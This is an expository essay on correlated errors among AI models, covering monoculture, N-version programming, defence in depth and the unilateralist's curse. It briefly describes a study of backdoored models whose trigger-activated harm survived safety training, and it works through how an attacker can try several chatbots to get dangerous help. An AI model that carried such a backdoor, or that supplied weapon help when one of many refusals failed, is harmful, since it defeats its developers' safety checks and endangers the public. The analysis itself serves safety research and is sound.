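Two very accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

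The largest set of results came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It covered 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On HELM, a set of evaluations from Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

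Some of this similarity has an obvious cause. When two of Meta's models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one was a version of the other that could also read images. The similarity between Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, is harder to explain. Both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A buyer who chose one as a backup for the other might have bought two nearly identical systems.

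Kim and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. In the Hugging Face data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same base architecture (by 7.6 points). On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

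More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimated share of joint errors on which they agreed was about 5 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and about 13.5 points higher on HELM. So models may become more alike as they improve, even if their developers never copy one another.

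Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. They started from the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

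They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that companies reusing their own work would not distort the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary check suggested that even a different architecture, Mamba, might not make models' errors much less similar. If so, replacing the transformer while keeping the same data and tests may add little variety.

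Similarity also affected how models graded one another. One of Alibaba's larger models judged a smaller Alibaba model to be right on 71% of open questions and a Meta model on 67%. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Meta model scored higher, 51% to 41%. All nine models that Goel and colleagues tested as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

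Both studies used models from before mid-2025. If more accurate models still tend to make more similar mistakes, today's leading models make even more similar mistakes than the ones tested, but the studies cannot show that.

### How much of this is question difficulty

These results depend on an assumption about how unrelated models would behave. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge that assumption in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, pointing out that even unrelated models will tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.

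Two unrelated models can seem suspiciously alike if a researcher ignores how questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones. Both score 60% overall, so a researcher who looks only at that score expects them to match on 52% of questions. But they will match on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall.

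Jo and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. They gave each answer option its own difficulty to account for especially tempting wrong answers. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, the excess shrank, but some remained.

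Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, but decided that it didn't explain the trend because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The newer analysis is more thorough because it estimates each question's difficulty instead of looking for a general pattern.

The correction can also hide real similarity, because it estimates a question's difficulty only from how many models fail it. If all the models share a blind spot, the method treats the question as hard and detects no unusual agreement. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which very probably share methods and data, the models appeared almost unrelated. Their similarity became visible when the researchers added other companies' models. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

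Jo and colleagues looked for further evidence by letting models differ along two dimensions of ability instead of one. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to their accuracy or the subjects they were good at. This suggests that common origins produce some of these models' shared errors. The HELM models varied along only one dimension, so the researchers could not tell whether those models were independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence.

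The 60% figure from HELM is therefore poor evidence that developers' choices have made models alike. It still helps show whether a second model would catch the first one's errors. If two models give the same tempting wrong answer, it matters little to a patient whether the training data or the question caused it.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect similar models could have on job seekers. They took 60 real CVs and 30 real job descriptions and had 20 models rate how well each applicant suited each job. They then simulated employers who interviewed the quarter of applicants their model rated highest.

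If all employers have the same vacancy and use the same model, they interview the same 25% of applicants and reject the other 75%. If twenty employers each interview 25% of applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. In the study, about 20% of applicants still got no interview when 20 different language models were spread across the employers. Variety among the models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than full independence would have. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates for that job.

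The results were different when each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one offer. Applicants who got a job were happier with it, on average, when all employers used the same model. The favoured applicants received many offers and could take the one they liked best, and the jobs they turned down went to others. The common model also reduced the advantage of applying to more employers. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

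Among the arrangements that used AI, employers did worst when they all shared one model, because they hired fewer of the applicants the researchers had rated highest. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did, but they were also more accurate, and here the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

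*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) found less reason to worry about exclusion. It tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, leaving that person without recourse. Even a single model gave somewhat different results when the instructions changed. The hiring simulation's quota may explain part of the contrast with these results. An employer who interviews only a quarter of applicants must reject the rest, however good they are, and twenty employers with fairly similar rankings will reject many of the same people.

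### Open-ended answers

Most conversations with a chatbot have no single correct answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 real requests that had many possible good answers, such as requests for a story or a slogan. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and reported 25 of the models in detail. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A similarity score near 1 means that two texts are very close in meaning.

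When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. National origin seemed to make little difference. DeepSeek's V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

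Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the answers. The answers formed two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They obtained answers from 43 of the original models and had another AI model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%. The rest was a long list of rare comparisons, so "two groups" was the wrong description. The corrected picture is worse in one respect, because one idea dominates instead of two. But the models did produce other comparisons, and a user who asked differently might get them.

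Schaeffer and colleagues objected mainly to the baseline. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was only about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original data. Models do repeat ideas more than the shared topic can explain, but by much less than the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 suggests.

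Neither team compared its results with answers from people, which is a serious gap because the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but left them out because they suspected that most came from chatbots.

They also tested whether users could get more variety by changing the request, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. One of their measures was the average dissimilarity between pairs of answers, which has the same form as Stirling's index. The wording clearly became more varied. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But more answers became impossible to classify, and the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been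 chance. Rewording a request is much cheaper than training a national model, but it may vary the style of the answers more than the ideas in them.

### Forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether different models could serve as independent forecasters. He gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error on each question was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Because the models might have seen some of the outcomes during training, Spiro also removed the most suspicious questions, but the correlation barely changed, to 0.78.

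He compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because uninformed forecasters can make similar errors independently. Two people who know nothing and answer every question with a number close to 50% will both be about 50 points too low when the event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly. Some of the 0.77 must come from this effect, since all three models were much less accurate than the Metaculus community. A fairer test would measure human forecasters on the same 568 questions in the same way.

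The direction of the errors is better evidence of similarity. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and checked whether the community's forecasts had moved towards the answers that the models later gave. They had, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth as events unfolded. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, and people with less practice may be more willing to trust a chatbot's answer.

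## When a variety of systems protects against common failure

Suppose a hospital uses three AI systems to pick out urgent messages from patients, and each system misses 5% of the urgent ones. A nurse reads every message that at least one system flags, so an urgent message goes unread only if all three miss it. If the systems fail independently, meaning that one system's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, all three miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the urgent messages, or 0.0125%. If they are copies of one system, they all miss the same 5%.

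Most real cases lie between full independence and identical failure. Suppose the three systems share one outcome with probability 0.3, so that all succeed or all fail, and otherwise fail independently. They then all overlook 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.0125% of urgent messages, or about 1.5%. Out of a million urgent messages, independent systems would all overlook 125, partly linked systems about 15,000, and identical systems 50,000. Adding a fourth or a tenth partly linked system would hardly help the hospital, because shared failures would still make every system overlook 1.5% of urgent messages.

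The benefit also depends on how people use the systems. If nurses read only the messages that at least two systems flag, two failures are enough to endanger a patient. Nurses would then miss 0.7% of urgent messages with independent systems and 2% with the partly linked ones. If a single failure is enough to cause harm, each added system makes harm more likely.

### Why separate development is not enough

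Engineers have long used spare parts to protect machines. Parts that wear out physically can fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a report on a NASA experiment, cautions that the same does not automatically hold for software. A program fails because of faults in its design rather than wear, and every copy has the same faults.

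N-version programming, which dates from 1978, is meant to protect against common failure. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voting mechanism selects the majority output. The method's supporters assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this assumption can fail even if the teams never communicate. In their model, each case has a difficulty, which is the probability that a program fails on it if one picks the program at random from all those that teams might write. On any one case, two programs fail independently. But over all cases:

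chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It is zero only if all cases are equally hard, so in this model independence is the best that separate teams can achieve.

Suppose one in ten urgent messages to the Nairobi hospital mixes Swahili with English slang. Systems trained mainly on English miss 41% of these messages and 1% of the others, or 5% overall. If the hospital buys two such systems from different companies, both will miss 0.41 × 0.41 of the mixed messages and 0.01 × 0.01 of the others, or 1.69% of all urgent messages. The formula gives the same result, with 0.25% from the squared average and 1.44% from the variance. The total is almost seven times the rate for independent systems, although neither company copied the other.

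Eckhardt and Lee also gave a condition under which several versions are better than one. A condition is needed because majority voting, for example, helps only on cases that most versions get right. A vote among three of these systems would reduce the share of overlooked messages from 5% to 3.7%, whereas a vote among three systems that failed independently would reduce it to 0.7%. If the systems overlooked more than half of the mixed messages, voting would cause the hospital to overlook even more of them.

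Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. A case can then be hard for one method and easy for the other:

chance that both fail = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

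Suppose a team trained the hospital's second system on records from Kenyan clinics. It handles mixed language well but overlooks 41% of messages about diseases that are rare in Kenya, which make up a different tenth of the total, and 1% of all others. The two systems then overlook the same messages at a rate of 0.41 × 0.01 in each difficult group and 0.01 × 0.01 in the remaining 80%. The total is 0.09% of all messages, compared with 0.25% for independent systems.

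The strongest mathematical argument for technodiversity is that if a different way of making AI does well where the dominant way does badly, using both can protect people better than if their failures were independent. But two quite different methods may still do badly on the same cases.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

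Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. They gave each student 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on one million random cases and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

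The students' programs were very reliable. Of the 27, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed, and the other four were right on more than 99%. But two or more programs failed on the same case much more often than independence would predict, and in some cases eight failed together. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the task were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

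Most of the students had only a few months' work experience, and Knight and Leveson tested only one task, so the experiment can't show how often professional teams' programs fail together. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied that some of them had described it inaccurately. The result undermines the practice of multiplying failure rates together to calculate how safe a system is, but N-version programming may still be useful, since several versions may fail less often than one.

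Some engineers ran two programs and had the system respond safely when they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew followed a backup procedure. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. In both cases, nobody had to know at once which program was right. But comparing the programs would not reveal a mistake that both had made.

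Testing also cannot easily show that systems almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. If two programs never fail together in a million tests, testers can be 95% confident only that the joint failure rate is below about three in a million. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, they would need about three billion tests without a joint failure. This limits how confidently anyone can claim that two AI safeguards will not fail together and allow a catastrophe.

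Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with many versions of one program, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Cost was a major obstacle to the original method. But if one model writes all the versions, they may have more in common than versions written by 27 students.

### When a better shared algorithm does harm

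A hospital can choose to buy systems that complement each other. In a market, buyers choose separately, and each may prefer a system that leaves them all worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), modelled this with two firms that each hire one person. The candidates have a true order of merit, which each firm estimates using either its own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. The firms' own algorithms make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the best-ranked candidate who is left.

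In a simplified example, three applicants are worth 10, 2 and 0 points to either firm. An algorithm either ranks them correctly or puts the best applicant last. Each firm's own algorithm makes this mistake 25% of the time, and the shared one 10% of the time. The table shows how many points a firm can expect.

| | If the other firm uses its own algorithm | If the other firm uses the shared algorithm |
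|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own algorithm | 5.69 | 5.28 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 6.48 | 5.50 |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 5.5 points. They would have got about 5.7 if both had kept their own algorithms, because they would have missed the best applicant less often. When they share an algorithm, one error is enough for both to pass her over, and that happens 10% of the time. With separate algorithms, both have to misjudge her, which happens only 6.25% of the time.

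The best arrangement is for one firm to use the shared algorithm and the other its own. They miss the best applicant only 2.5% of the time and get 11.75 points between them, compared with 11 if both use the shared algorithm. But the firm that keeps its own algorithm gets only 5.28 points, so neither wants to be that firm. A payment of a quarter of a point would be enough to persuade one of them, and together they would gain three quarters of a point. A government could defend its spending on a national AI model in the same way, provided the model made different mistakes.

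Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain assumptions, this trap exists however accurate the firms' own algorithms are, because some better shared algorithm exists that each firm prefers but that lowers the average quality of the people hired. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, however, that the loss in the model is modest and occurs only under particular conditions.

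Later work puts an upper bound on such losses. Hedden and Raghavan report that the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses for itself, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. These results are about totals, but a safety regulator may care more about rare cases in which everyone fails at once, which a small average loss can hide.

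### A defence of monoculture

Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, a co-creator of the 2021 model, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics think. They focus on an extreme case in which every firm uses the same algorithm to make the whole hiring decision.

The most common objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that anyone it ranks badly will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms cannot all hire the same person. Once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next has to hire the runner-up. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, unless using a variety of algorithms creates more jobs.

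Using many hiring algorithms instead of one could change who misses out. Critics fear that one biased algorithm will exclude a whole social group, while 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share its bias. But a person might come second on all 90 lists and still miss out because each firm hires a different favourite. If nothing is known about the algorithms, every group is equally at risk under both arrangements. Variety is safer if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, while a single algorithm is safer if none of them is. Bias may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of 90.

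Another version of the objection is that variety at least gives everyone a chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants differ in merit, so equal chances may not be fair. Suppose fairness required a 90% chance for one applicant and 10% for another. Giving the job to the first for certain would be closer to that than tossing a coin would.

They also do not accept that a single algorithm must reject the same people every year. A good algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work. Different algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The first hires A and the second hires C. If both firms then reverse their rankings, B still gets no job.

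Hedden and Raghavan also consider two opposing objections about agency. One is that a shared algorithm gives people no way to learn from a rejection and do better at the next firm. They reply that an algorithm can reward things people can change, such as their education, and that applying to many firms is easier for people with money. The other is that people will study a single algorithm and find ways to trick it. But when firms use many algorithms, an applicant can still pick one firm and trick its algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither objection gives a compelling reason to prefer variety.

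Hedden and Raghavan's reply about exclusion is convincing for jobs, and they extend it to loans and university places, which are also limited. It works less well for medicine, because nothing stops every hospital from overlooking the same symptom, and one hospital's mistake doesn't make the next more likely to notice it. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that medicine and criminal justice have different structures, and leave them to later research.

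### Why information still favours variety

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive is that several algorithms together can provide more information than one. In one simulation, each of 1,000 applicants had a true quality, and every estimate of it contained a random error. Firms that made separate estimates hired better applicants than firms that shared a single estimate.

This advantage shrinks when the algorithms make similar errors, as current models often do. Competition can weaken a monoculture, because a firm gains by finding good applicants whom everyone else has overlooked.

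A second informational objection, which Hedden and Raghavan call perhaps the most compelling, is that a single algorithm may stop exploring. For example, doctors might choose between two treatments with unknown success rates by giving whichever has worked better so far. If they all share one record and the better treatment happens to fail in its first few patients, they stop using it and never learn that they were wrong. But if separate groups of doctors learn only from their own patients, some group will probably keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record fails to identify the better option more often than separate records do.

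This resembles the lock-in that Arthur described, except that here people abandon the better option because they know too little about it. It also supports the case for separate technological paths, since a society that follows a neglected path produces evidence that can help others if they eventually see it.

Hedden and Raghavan think these failures may be less common in practice. Online platforms show some lower-ranked results to learn more about them, and a few users who ignore the recommendations can supply the missing evidence. Firms also have to try lower-ranked applicants once other firms have hired the favourites. Still, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 workers over 200 rounds of hiring, firms that started with separate information did better than firms that all started with the same information.

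Their answer to both informational objections is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgements of many. In the hiring simulation, each estimate had a typical error of 0.5, while the average of 25 independent estimates had a typical error of 0.1. The ensemble hired slightly better people than the separate algorithms because every decision used all the information. In the repeated simulation, it lost much less through poor choices than the other arrangements, and it was about as good as a variety of algorithms at producing the evidence needed to identify the best workers.

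An ensemble may be hard to build. Someone has to collect each firm's data, pay for the separate models and keep them up to date. Hedden and Raghavan add that consulting every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

An ensemble has two further safety weaknesses. Averaging its models' answers will not correct the error if most of them do poorly on the same cases. If everyone depends on one ensemble, a faulty update or an outage affects them all, however varied its models are. An ensemble can make good use of variety, but someone still has to develop its different models.

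### AI traders with the same information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens when many AI agents trade in one market. They divided each agent's behaviour into two parts. One part pushes the price towards the asset's true value. The rest is a response to other things, such as recent trends or market stories. If these other responses are unrelated across agents, they mostly cancel out. If they are correlated, some of their effect remains:

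variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's other responses, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could remove only about half of it, leaving at least 0.010. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while having the same developer made no clear difference. The trend with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because it rests on only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

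The researchers then simulated a market in which the true value of an asset rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI agents traded alongside others that bought and sold at random. As the share of AI agents grew, the price followed the true value more closely. The AI agents' similar behaviour did no harm when they had accurate information, because they all pushed the price towards the true value.

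In another version, every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The price error grew with the number of AI agents. When all the traders were AI agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. With neutral comments, all of the AI agents' orders moved the price in the right direction. With the misleading comments, 68% of orders from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, compared with 54% from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from its Claude Sonnet 4.6.

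Each simulated market contained only one kind of AI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have resisted the false comments. A mixture might have failed too, because all three models were misled. Part of the result may also reflect obedience more than poor judgement, because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower value. Agents with separate sources of information might have been a better protection than agents with different designs.

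In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) identify a similar danger inside organisations, which they call "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. They also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. A bank that wants a second opinion should therefore have the second system answer before receiving the first system's answer.

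### Shared data and shared base models

If several users have access to only one dataset, they may hope to get variety by training several models on it. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically when this works. They consider models that answer yes or no and ask how likely all of them are to be wrong about the same person.

Sometimes a model makes an error because of chance in training, such as the random numbers it starts from. Retraining with new random numbers can then produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability that all the models fail falls exponentially as the number of models grows.

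At other times the dataset lacks the necessary information. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a condition that changes how a doctor should read their symptoms. A random dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with this condition. Ten models trained on that dataset would all lack the same evidence, so they might all fail the same patient while being very accurate on everyone else. Training more models on the same data would not change the chance of missing this group, but collecting five times as much data would reduce it to 0.7%.

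Cohen and colleagues suggest that, in some settings, users should divide their data. Two models trained on separate halves may each be less accurate than one trained on all of it, but they may fail together less often than two copies of that model.

A shared base model creates a similar problem. Suppose that for a given patient, nine base models in ten lead to a system with a 1% chance of error, and the tenth leads to one with a 41% chance. If two hospitals each pick a base model at random, the chance that both fail the patient is 0.25%. If they pick one at random and share it, the chance rises to 1.69%. The figures match those in the example of the mixed messages because the mathematics is the same, with base models in place of cases. Two countries that adapt the same base model run this risk even if their local texts have nothing in common.

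*CyberInsecurity*, a widely cited 2003 report by Dan Geer and colleagues, argues that a network of computers running identical software can fall to a single attack. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, a 2026 paper by Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, finds a similar problem in AI: models distilled from the same teacher share weaknesses.

### Safety techniques that fail together

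Variety can also exist within a single system, when its developers use several techniques to make it safe. Engineers call this defence in depth. The same arithmetic applies, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains. Suppose a developer can use either one technique that fails 1% of the time or ten that each fail 10% of the time, and any one working technique is enough to prevent harm. If the ten fail independently, all ten fail at once only one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, they do so 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

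Partial dependence can be enough to reverse the choice. If the ten techniques share one outcome with probability 0.3, as in the example of the three hospital systems, they all fail about 3% of the time, so the developer would be safer with the one better technique.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques. Two train a model on ratings of its answers, one using ratings from people and the other using ratings from an AI that follows written rules. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the results. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed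 system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai examined these techniques against seven conditions under which each might fail. One is a high "safety tax", the money or performance given up to make a system safe. Developers under pressure may skip a technique if its safety tax is too high, however well it works. Another is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which could make a system too capable for a technique to work. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, but also find notable differences.

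Training on human ratings works only if people can recognise a good answer, and debate works only if true claims are easier to defend before a human judge than false ones, so both might fail on a subject where people are easily misled. Dung and Mai also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Training on human ratings, fine-tuning on good examples and training against difficult inputs could all fail to remove it, even in combination.

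The analysis of the seven techniques is theoretical, so it cannot measure how often they fail together. But it gives developers a reason to consider more than each technique's own failure rate, because a less reliable technique may add more safety than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case a problem appears that current training cannot handle.

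The techniques that developers can combine most easily may also be the most likely to share weaknesses, because they all fit the usual way of training a language model. These techniques include both kinds of ratings and representation engineering. Scientist AI departs much further from the usual approach, and nobody yet knows whether developers could combine the two.

### The condition technodiversity has to meet

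Technodiversity reduces the risk of common failure if a new system tends to succeed where existing systems fail, and if people can act on its answer before harm occurs. The new system does not have to be better overall. Suppose the Nairobi hospital already has a system trained mainly on English, which overlooks 41% of urgent mixed-language messages and 1% of other urgent messages. Adding a second system of the same kind would leave 1.69% of urgent messages unnoticed by both. Adding a weaker system that overlooked 10% of urgent messages of either kind would leave only 0.5%. Even a system that overlooked a third of urgent messages of either kind would leave slightly fewer unnoticed than a second system of the same kind would. It might also raise more false alarms, though, which the nurses would have to handle.

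A Kenyan model could meet the first part of the condition if its developers had used different data, a different base model or a different method, but Kenyan ownership alone would not be enough.

The second part depends on the hospital, which needs a working connection to the other system, staff who know what to do when the two systems disagree, and a safe response, such as having a nurse read the message.

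This condition also shows where Hui's idea differs from the engineering argument. His technodiversity includes technologies with different purposes, but a backup has to do the same job as the system it replaces. A social network designed for groups cannot take over when a diagnostic system fails. Technologies with different purposes may still make a society safer by making it less dependent on any one technology, or by producing knowledge that a single path would miss. Those benefits are harder to measure than joint failures.

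Everyday errors that two systems share are simple to measure. Before buying a second system, the hospital could run both on several thousand old messages that doctors have already sorted, and count the urgent ones that both miss.

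## How a variety of developers and rules can weaken oversight

The Nairobi hospital is in danger only when all its systems overlook the same message, but someone who wants help with a nerve agent needs only one chatbot that will give it.

Suppose three chatbots each give dangerous help in response to 5% of such requests. If they fail independently, all three refuse 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, of the requests, so at least one helps with the other 14.3%. If they are copies of one system, they all help with the same 5%. For n independent systems that each fail with probability p:

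chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With twenty independent chatbots, the chance is 64%.

The number of failures is the same whether the chatbots are copies or independent. If someone puts 100 requests to all three, they will give about 15 dangerous answers in total. Copies give them to the same five requests, while independent systems spread them over about fourteen. Spreading failures out helps patients, because another system can catch what the first one missed. On average, it makes no difference to harms that add up, such as small billing errors. It is worse when the first failure causes most of the harm, as with instructions for a weapon.

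The 14.3% figure also depends on the attacker being able to try all three chatbots. If two of them are open only to vetted customers, the attacker can try only one and has a 5% chance.

### Well-meaning developers who decide alone

The same arithmetic applies to people's decisions. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members want only the common good, and in which each member can take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each member acts on her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group.

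Suppose ten laboratories each have a model that could help people design pathogens, and each must decide whether to publish its weights. Publishing any of them would be a mistake, but each laboratory has a 5% chance of misjudging this. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To bring that down to 5%, the risk with only one laboratory, each of the ten would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time, so each would need to be more careful than a single developer would.

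*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse, a similar problem at auctions. The winning bidder valued the item more highly than everyone else did, so may well have paid too much. Likewise, the laboratory that publishes first is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

The curse depends on the laboratories making different mistakes. If all ten relied on the same test, they would be wrong together 5% of the time, so the risk of publication would be 5% instead of 40%. The hospital had the opposite problem, because its danger came from shared mistakes.

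The unilateralist's curse also depends on how each laboratory reasons. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common belief that the curse applies to all agents, because a careful agent can allow for it. Suppose publication was as likely to be safe as dangerous before anyone ran tests, and each laboratory's tests are right 95% of the time. A laboratory whose own tests point to safety should put the odds at 19 to 1 in favour of safety. If it then learns that two others ran independent tests and found danger, the odds become 19 × 1/19 × 1/19, or 19 to 1 against, and it should not publish.

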